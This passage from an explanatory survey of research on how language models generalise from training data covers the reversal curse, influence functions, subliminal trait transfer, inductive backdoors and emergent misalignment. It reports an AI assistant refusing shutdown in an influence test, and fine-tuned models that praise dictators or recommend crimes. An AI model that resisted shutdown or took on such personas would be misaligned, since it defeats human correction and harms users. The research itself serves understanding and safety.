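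- Sixty-nine syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should infer that all troff are yomp.
- A hierarchy of 110 categories, with the structure of real animals and objects but nonsense names, described in 2,200 short articles. If gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), then gruds are rony.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
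|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Near perfect | About as good as the prompt |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Worst of the three | Somewhat better | Best of the three |
| Syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Hierarchy, reversals and syllogisms | Some success | Better | Often better than the prompt |
| Hierarchy, categories with only one stated fact | Poor | Barely better | Still poor |

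The celebrity questions had four candidate names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always preferred names it was required to predict during training. The correct names had only appeared at the start of a sentence, before their descriptions. The near-zero score therefore reflects a learned preference for the wrong names as well as a missing connection from descriptions to names.

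Fine-tuning did better on reversals in the hierarchy, where other facts could help. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which is another association between eagles and birds.

The prompt's advantage also depends on the words used and the model. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the in-context scores fell considerably. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning.

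The researchers generated the added inferences by having a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole training set as context and asked it to work out what followed from each document in combination with the others. They then fine-tuned on the original documents and the inferences together. The documents already implied everything in the inferences, but once "glon are less dangerous than femp" is in the training data, the model no longer needs to reverse anything to answer the test question. It already did that reasoning in context when it generated the inferences, and fine-tuning stores the result.

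### Reasoning before answering

Another option is to have the model reason when it is asked a question. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, 2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate hierarchies of invented facts, with 7,140 documents for each. They then taught it to write out its reasoning, first from a few worked examples and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The practice questions covered only one hierarchy. For comparison, they fine-tuned another model on data that also included inferences about that hierarchy.

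On both syllogisms and the hierarchy it had not practised on, the reasoning model did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. On that hierarchy, the added inferences gave no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, which confirms that they had not taught the model a general way to draw conclusions from its weights. Reasoning helps more widely because once the model writes a fact down, the fact is in its context and the model can combine it with others.

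Strict reversals, in which no chain of other facts leads to the answer, remained difficult. Reasoning helped with these on the second hierarchy, but the model still scored far below one with the documents in its prompt. On the first hierarchy, the model trained on added inferences did better than the reasoning model, probably because its training data contained the reversed statements.

Chaudhry and colleagues also returned to the fictitious celebrities, this time training the model to output names at random from the full list of 120 so that every name had some chance of appearing as an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed even with 16 attempts per question, so a preference for the wrong names cannot fully explain the reversal curse.

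The reasoning model sometimes succeeded by trial and error. When asked which free-diver had swum with the Kraken, it recalled one name after another and what each person was known for, rejecting an architect, a hoverboard racer and a mystery writer. Each check went from name to description, as in training. This works only if the model produces the right name and recalls the description correctly. It would probably be much less practical if the candidates were everyone in the model's training data instead of 120 people.

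### One stored fact or two

Developers can also change how models are trained. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They argued that even training on the whole internet would not solve the problem, because many facts appear too rarely to occur in both orders. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

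A model that passes such a test might have stored one fact that it can use in either direction, or two separate facts, one for each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for evidence of each in models trained with two methods that hide parts of a sentence. In masked language modelling, the model sees the words on both sides of a gap and predicts what is missing. The other method gives an ordinary left-to-right model a sentence with a gap and trains it to predict the complete sentence.

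The last column of the table gives the accuracy when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for.

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with a masked copy | Required name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Both methods therefore worked only if training had made the model predict that name from the rest of the sentence, which is much the same task as answering the reversed question.

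Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the network's internal activations when it recalled a fact forwards and backwards, and found that they were far apart. A simple classifier could not reliably tell whether a step between activations led from a fact to its own reverse or to certain other facts. In the left-to-right model, it could not even distinguish the reverse from unrelated facts. This suggests that the network had stored the two directions as separate facts, although the test could only detect linear relationships and a more complicated link might exist.

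The transformer design does not rule out learning to reverse facts. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard transformers on artificial facts in which each person or relation was a single symbol instead of a name made up of tokens. The training data included both directions for one group of entities and only one direction for another. The models' mean reciprocal rank on the missing directions was between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so always ranking it first would score 1.

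Wang and Sun suggest that ordinary names cause two problems. The network may represent a person differently as an input and as an answer, and so fail to connect the two. Learning about one person can also disturb what the network has stored about others with similar names. Wang and Sun's models also had far more examples to learn the rule from, with between 2,500 and 100,000 entities in the two-way group, compared with Berglund and colleagues' 30 two-way facts.

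### Text that a model can recite but not use

The wording and sentence order of training text can keep a model from answering a question about a fact in it, even when the question runs in the same direction as the text. A model that can reproduce a passage verbatim, as some do with whole books, may be unable to answer a simple question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, in that order.

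The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had memorised the biographies, since they could predict the start of each fact with more than 99% accuracy, but they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Using larger models, training for more than a thousand passes through the biographies and changing the fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

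Changing the biographies did:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple decoders to read facts from the network's internal state as it processed a biography. With one biography per person, the decoders could barely read the employer until just before the model had to name it. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything earlier in the text, for example predicting Meta from a birth date of October 2, 1996 and a communications degree from MIT. A question supplies only the name, so the model can't use this method to answer it. With varied and shuffled biographies, the decoders could read all six facts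 with nearly 100% accuracy soon after the name.

The results for birth dates support this explanation. The birth date always came straight after the name, and the models answered 33% of questions about it correctly even with only one biography per person.

The failures on the biographies and the reversal curse have a common cause. Next-token training teaches a model to produce a fact in the contexts where that fact appeared, and the model may not retrieve it in others. Training a model to predict words from the text on both sides of them does not fully solve the problem, because masked models similar to BERT also failed to answer most kinds of question about the biographies.

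Including questions earlier worked better. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person in the training data. Including several varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one. A language model may therefore be able to answer questions about an obscure person partly because it was trained on many accounts of famous people.

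### Facts that no document states

In other experiments, models have drawn conclusions from their training data that no single document stated. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the relevant information is in the weights and not in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early example. Researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they later prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although the prompt did not mention the language.

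The training data in that experiment stated the fact, whereas *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested facts that models could only infer by combining many documents. For example, each document might give the distance between a code-named city and one real city, so that it takes several documents to identify the hidden city. Fine-tuned models could infer hidden facts of this kind, state them and use them in quite different tasks.

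Models can also infer which sources are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which the training data agreed with some sources and contradicted others. The models then learned more new information from the sources that the data had agreed with.

Models can pass these tests yet fail to reverse a single sentence, possibly because the tests usually give them the same cue as the training data. Every document about the hidden city contains its code name, and representing that name like the city's real name helps the model predict the distances. Much of the inference has therefore already happened during training when the code name appears in a question. A strict reversal gives the model a cue from which it has never had to predict the answer.

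This would also explain why models succeed only some of the time. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models had trouble combining facts from their training data, even when related facts were next to each other in the text. The models did the same reasoning easily when the facts were in the prompt. Out-of-context reasoning shows that fine-tuning can teach a model more than the sentences it was trained on, but so far fine-tuning is a less dependable way to get a model to draw conclusions than putting the facts in the prompt.

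### Learning a pattern by either route

Prompts have less of an advantage when the task is to learn a pattern from examples. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, each with one of two meaningless labels. When the pairs are plotted as points on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels. The researchers either put up to 200 examples of each label in the prompt or trained the model on the same examples.

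Accuracy on new points was similar for prompting and fine-tuning and rose at a similar rate, but the errors differed. With the examples in its prompt, the model tended to place the dividing line near the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number was larger. This tendency was weaker after fine-tuning. The prompted model also tended to reuse the label of an earlier example that shared one of the numbers. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model continued the alternation regardless of the numbers, so it gave every new point the same label.

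Inside the network, fine-tuning grouped the points into two clusters, one for each label, while in-context learning preserved more of the differences between the points. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this loss of detail could explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises poorly. They did not test whether it causes the errors, and they used only medium-sized models.

The way a model generalises from information in its prompt probably comes from pretraining. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* found that transformers trained on artificial data relied mostly on similarity to the examples in their context. Transformers trained on natural language were more likely to apply a rule, and larger ones did so more often.

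In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning clearly beat prompting at teaching models artificial languages. They tested 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on languages defined by exact grammars. The models either trained on valid strings or had the same strings in their prompt. The researchers then measured how often a model gave a valid string a higher probability per token than a string with one mistake. Guessing would score 0.5, and always favouring the valid string would score 1.

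With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. In-context learning varied much more across models. With up to 32 examples, the most that fit in every model's context window, the average ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen models. Only a few models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, did nearly as well with in-context learning as with fine-tuning on the same number of examples. Replacing the symbols with tokens that are rare in pretraining data, while keeping the grammar the same, made in-context learning worse and affected fine-tuning less.

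Fine-tuning lost its advantage when Ghosh and colleagues changed the rules of the grammar. The two methods then performed equally, and both did well only on the language most similar to the original.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement among earlier comparisons to unequal conditions. Some studies fine-tuned models for only one pass through the data, while others compared models of different sizes or used different numbers of examples. The kind of test matters too. In the artificial languages, each new string followed the same rules as hundreds of training strings, and training had directly improved the model's ability to predict such strings. Lampinen and colleagues instead asked for conclusions that followed from the training sentences but that the model had never been trained to predict.

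## Tracing an answer back to training documents

Researchers who fine-tune a model on invented facts know which documents it learned each fact from, because they wrote the documents. To explain an ordinary answer from a pretrained model, researchers have to search an enormous training set for the documents that influenced the answer. A keyword search can find documents that might have supplied the answer, but it can't show that the answer depends on them.

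### Retraining without a document

The ideal test is to remove the document, train the model again from scratch and compare the two models. Let θ be the weights after training on everything, θ₋z the weights after training without document z, and f a quantity of interest, such as the log probability of a particular answer. Removing z then changes f by

f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

Repeating this for every document in a large training set would take too much computation. The result is also noisy, since two runs on the same data can end with different weights if their random starting points differ. And if the training set contains ten copies of a passage, removing one may change almost nothing, even when the answer depends on the passage.

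### The influence function

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without any retraining. Hampel developed the idea in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. The derivation starts by adding an adjustable amount ε of example z to the average training loss:

J(θ, ε) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

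Here N is the number of training examples and L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Setting ε to −1/N cancels z's term in the average, which is the same as removing z from the training data.

1. Training has minimised the loss, so its gradient is zero. (The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes with each weight.)
2. If ε changes slightly, the weights must shift to keep the gradient at zero. This requires H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, where H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the average loss changes with each weight.
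3. Solving for the shift gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
4. Multiplying by the gradient of the output turns the shift in the weights into a change in f:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

An example therefore has a large influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that changes the output. The inverse Hessian reduces this influence in directions where moving the weights would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data.

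The simplest case is a model that is a single number θ, fitted to 100 numbers with the loss ½(x − θ)². The best θ is their mean, which is 5 in this example. One of the numbers is 15. The gradient of its loss is 5 − 15 = −10, the Hessian is 1, and the output is θ itself, so ∇f is 1. The influence is therefore 10. Removing the number corresponds to ε = −1/100, so the mean should change by 10 × (−1/100) = −0.100. The other 99 numbers add up to 485, so their mean is 4.899 and the true change is −0.101. The estimate is slightly off because it assumes that the mean changes linearly with ε.

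### Approximations for large models

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights. Developers usually stop training language models before that, and many different settings may fit the data equally well, in which case H has no inverse. The size of H is another obstacle, since it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply the method to models of that size. They made several approximations:

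- They replaced H with a related table that always has an inverse.
- They treated the network's layers as independent and built each layer's part of the table from much smaller ones, a technique called EK-FAC.
- They included only the weights of the feed-forward layers and left out attention.
- They searched a sample of the training data, usually at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens.

Replacing H also changes what the method estimates. It now approximates how the finished model would change if the example were given more weight and the model were kept close to its current weights and predictions, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues therefore expected it to miss abrupt changes during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit. Induction heads, which appear suddenly in small transformers, may be an example.

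### Influence in models of different sizes

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. They found that the influence on a typical answer was spread over many training sequences. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer.

A score of 1 means that another copy of the sequence would raise the log probability of the whole answer by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight answers in this analysis. This is evidence that the model did not copy these answers from a few passages, although a sample could miss the passages that mattered most.

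In larger models, influential sequences were related to the answer more abstractly. In one test, an AI assistant refused to be shut down and said it wanted to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared only words with this reply. One was about Anglican churches that had grown used to existing under their own authority. For the largest model, the top sequence was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal is sorry that its human crew cannot stay. Another top sequence described a man close to death in a desert.

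Even in the largest model, a training sequence had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. This fits the reversal curse and suggests that it affects pretraining as well as fine-tuning.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare how models recall facts with how they do simple mathematics. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them wrongly, and 40 mathematical questions that required written steps. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations.

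For each answer, the researchers ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents by influence and checked whether the top 500 contained the answer. For mathematical questions, they also counted cases in which separate documents contained the individual steps.

| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

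A lack of suitable documents does not fully explain the low figures for mathematics. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents that contained the result of a step but ranked outside the top 500.

The documents that influenced answers to mathematical questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For the slope questions, documents with a formula or code for the slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly depended on separate sets of documents. Questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning also mostly did not share influential documents, so similar wording is unlikely to explain the overlap among the mathematical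 questions.

Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents instead of retrieving answers. They acknowledged that the models might depend on rare documents missing from their sample of 5 million, which was only a small part of the training data. They thought this unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers, and the relevance of the documents they did find supports their view. Their evidence covers only easy problems that the models could solve at least 80% of the time.

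### Tests with a known cause

A training document about slopes didn't necessarily influence a model's answer about slopes. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on cases where they had established the cause themselves. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property from a training set, then trained one model with those sentences and another without them. If only the first model had learned the property, the sentences were probably responsible, and an accurate method should rank them highly.

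The properties were four points of English grammar and a large set of facts, such as which city is a country's capital. The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The table shows what share of the ten most influential sentences had the right property, using the best of three versions of the method. For facts, a sentence had to mention both names to count, such as "Paris" and "France".

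| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| Phrases such as "there are few" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, or words such as "anymore" that need a negative | At most 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on mixed text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, found sentences with reflexives every time. It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on everything else.

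Many of the apparent errors were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences from one version of the method mentioned just one of the two names, and only 19% mentioned both. A sentence that mentions only Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city. Some results were probably side effects of the scoring, which favoured very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

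These results make the percentages in Ruis and colleagues' study harder to interpret. An influence ranking can miss many of the sentences that taught a model a fact, so an answer's absence from the top 500 is weak evidence that the model didn't rely on it. The contrast between facts and mathematics is more reliable because both figures came from the same method. But the method's success varied from 26% to 86% between properties, and Sindlinger and colleagues did not test a mathematical procedure, so part of the contrast could arise because the method finds some kinds of document better than others. This is a less likely explanation for the consistent influence of documents about slopes.

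### Removing the influential sentences

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained models to check whether influential sentences had really mattered. They studied 15 points of grammar in five small transformers, each with 67 million weights and trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each point, they first set aside the sentences that directly contained the construction. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training data, and retrained the model from the same starting weights.

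For comparison, they also removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 points of grammar and in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy also fell less when they removed the sentences that best matched the test vocabulary than when they removed the influential ones. Removing the influential sentences for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 percentage points.

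The removed sentences often had part of the structure being tested. One test measures whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" when another noun comes between the subject and the reflexive. An influential sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no intervening noun. The models had evidently learned the harder construction partly from simpler ones.

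This is strong evidence that influence functions can find text a model's grammar depends on, including text that doesn't contain the construction. But it concerns the combined effect of 60,000 sentences, so it doesn't validate the score of any single document. The largest losses were also generally on constructions the models had barely learned in the first place. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for these comparisons, which would be far too expensive with models the size of Command R.

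Removing examples from fine-tuning data has given less encouraging results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have reached a minimum, and the fact that a change in the weights does not necessarily produce a matching change in behaviour.

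Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the examples that taught four open models to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples ranked most influential, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. When they kept those examples' questions but rewrote the answers as refusals, the models declined much more often. Rewriting random examples had a smaller effect. The ranking therefore identified examples that could change the behaviour, but it did not reliably predict the effect of removing them.

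One possible reason for the difference from Dai and colleagues' results is that a pretrained model already has much of the behaviour before fine-tuning begins, so removing some fine-tuning examples may make little difference. The small transformers, by contrast, had to learn all their grammar from the data the researchers were removing.

Another source of error is the training algorithm. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a related method that estimates an example's effect by following it through each later training step. They compared its estimates with the true effect of leaving an example out of one step and repeating the rest of training. The method's usual formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries over part of earlier steps.

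For GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For a Llama model with a billion weights, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. The remaining errors grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining, so documents from early in a long pretraining run are likely to be especially hard to trace this way.

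Whole documents may also be too large a unit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to trace toxic language in a small Pythia model. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated words in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead penalised selected tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

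The output also has to be specific enough to trace. Measuring influence on a single answer tends to favour documents with similar wording, so in *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead traced a direction in the model's activations that represented a concept. This helped them find the fine-tuning data behind misaligned personas.

### Number sequences that transmit a preference

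In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, called the teacher, to love cats, and have it generate sequences of numbers.
2. They filter out anything that refers openly to cats.
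3. They fine-tune the original model, now called the student, on 10,000 of these samples without the instruction, then ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

A student model trained on numbers that a teacher model generated sometimes acquires the teacher's preference. One reply quoted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) is "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" According to *Beyond Owls* (2026), a preference for owls passes from teacher to student when both share a base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the numbers contained a hint that any model could understand, the student's starting weights would matter less.

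Starting weights matter because the same weights produce both the numbers and the answers about animals. In a toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that both start at zero, the output on number prompts is w₁ + 2w₂ and the owl score is w₂. Raising w₂ to 1 creates a teacher with an owl score of 1, but it also changes its number output from 0 to 2.

A student whose weights both start at zero is trained to output 2 on number prompts. Gradient descent moves the two weights in the ratio 1 to 2 and ends at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.8. The student's owl score rises to 0.8 without any training on owls. If the student's number output were w₁ − 2w₂ instead, the same training would lower its owl score to −0.8.

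The same reasoning applies to larger networks, at least for small changes. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by Δ, and that a table J records how the outputs on the training prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. With a squared-error loss, one step of gradient descent moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

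Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, a small enough step can't take the student further from the teacher's weights. If the two models start from different weights, J is different for each and the guarantee disappears.

The calculation doesn't predict which of the teacher's traits the student will acquire, or how strongly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

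In most of these experiments, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites Blank and colleagues' explanation that the instruction has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, as in activation steering, and that the student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction during fine-tuning.

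The trait does leave statistical traces in the numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the numbers in the teacher's sequences with random draws that followed the frequencies of the first numbers the teacher produced. In small Pythia models, these sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect. Schrodi and colleagues, whose work is described in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that the effect depends mainly on the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those positions from training removed most of the effect.

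It is less certain how common the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes them. The calculation with J applies to any gradient descent training, but it gives no minimum size for the effect, which could be negligible in fine-tuning without LoRA.

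Even if the effect is limited to certain kinds of fine-tuning, it shows that a document's subject is an unreliable guide to its influence. The influence function measures how the gradients of the output and the example overlap, and has no term for subject matter. In the toy model, training on numbers has a positive influence on the owl score because both depend on w₂.

This complicates the usual check on an influence ranking, which is to read the top documents and see whether they make sense. Grosse and colleagues set aside sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens because these often appeared irrelevant, but they did not know whether the influence was an error or a real effect. Someone reading the cat-loving teacher's numbers would probably have dismissed them too. Retraining without the suspect text can distinguish errors from real effects, if researchers remove enough of it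 to produce a measurable change.

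## Fine-tuning on nineteenth-century bird names

A student model can pick up a love of cats from number sequences that look meaningless to people. Other training data can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the data's subject, but in ways that people can make sense of afterwards. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to give outdated names for birds. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were still the nineteenth century.

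The dataset has only 208 examples, and the model trained on each one three times. In every example, the user asks for a species of bird and the assistant replies with a name such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the names come from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) and are no longer in use. No example mentions a date, an invention or a government.

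After this training, the model named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38. The country had that many from 1876 to 1889, but only 26 when Audubon's book appeared, so the model's answer did not simply reflect the book's date. Betley and colleagues use "persona" loosely here, to mean a set of behaviours based on the assumption that it is the nineteenth century.

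Other harmless data had similar effects. One model learned to use German names for cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. It then behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used German city names to test whether models can describe their own hidden habits. "I use the name Danzig instead of Gdańsk" counted as a narrow description, and "I volunteer German nationalist and imperial-era history" as a broad one.

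Another model learned to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The model's internal features related to Israel in general became more active, but its features for Israeli food did not.

Betley and colleagues also found the effect when they repeated some of their experiments on open models, but Clarke and colleagues note that it was much weaker than in GPT-4.1. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B on 600 requests answered with old names. At most 10% of the models' answers to general questions then had a nineteenth-century character. With 5,000 requests, the figure was at most 4.9%, whether all the names were old or all were still in use. It is not obvious why modern names should produce any period answers. Some may be false positives, because Clarke and colleagues found that the AI model judging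 the answers was lenient.

### Why the change spreads beyond birds

Betley and colleagues explain the result in Bayesian terms:

p(persona | training answers) ∝ p(training answers | persona) × p(persona)

A modern assistant would be very unlikely to give only archaic names, so the training data is strong evidence against that persona. A persona that is old-fashioned about everything and one that is old-fashioned only about birds fit the data equally well, so which is more likely depends on the prior. GPT-4.1's pretraining data contained many nineteenth-century speakers, real and fictional, and probably none who were old-fashioned only about birds.

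Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fully old-fashioned persona starts with a probability of 0.1% and the one that is old-fashioned only about birds starts with 0.0001%. Suppose also that either persona is 50 times more likely than the modern assistant to produce each archaic name.

| Archaic names so far | Modern assistant | Old-fashioned throughout | Old-fashioned only about birds |
|---|---|---|---|
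| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 28.5% | 71.4% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 99.1% | 0.1% |

More bird names would make the modern assistant even less likely, but the fully old-fashioned persona would always be 1,000 times more likely than the one that is old-fashioned only about birds.

Fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation, so something in the training process has to serve as the prior. Betley and colleagues suggest that this is a penalty on complexity. They cite experiments by Turner and colleagues with harmful medical advice. A model that misbehaved only on medical questions had a larger parameter norm than one that misbehaved broadly, though both fitted the data equally well. Roughly, the narrow behaviour required a bigger change to the weights. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises later work by Soligo and colleagues, which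 also concludes that the broad change is the easier solution. Betley and colleagues did not measure the norm for the models trained on bird names. They add that brief training on 208 examples probably leaves the model reliant on the representations it already has.

They offer this explanation after the fact, and have no general theory that would predict how a model will generalise from a new dataset. Memorising "use old names for birds" ought to be easy, since all the training questions are so similar. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, said "we don't have a full explanation", because neural networks can learn very specific behaviours.

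If the explanation is right, examples of normal behaviour on other subjects should favour a narrower persona. Evans described to Qureshi an experiment of this kind, which trained a model on recipes that were normal except that those with fish or seafood contained a harmful ingredient. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to make money in the maritime industry. The normal recipes had limited the bad behaviour to prompts about the sea, but not to recipes.

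*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also reports an objection by Minder and colleagues, who argue that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless data. Such a mixture is more realistic, but the recipe experiment suggests that it can also make a broad change harder to detect.

### Insecure code

Researchers first studied this kind of spread with harmful data. In what they call emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Betley and colleagues published in early 2025. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight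 selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

When the training prompts presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it. An assistant that hides a flaw from a user is probably malicious or careless, but one that writes a flawed example for a class is doing what the user asked.

This contrast does not appear in every model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets, and it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. The expected difference did appear in a more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers. For 69% of the test prompts, the first training step on insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on educational code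 did. But the difference was small, about 7% of the movement that both datasets produced.

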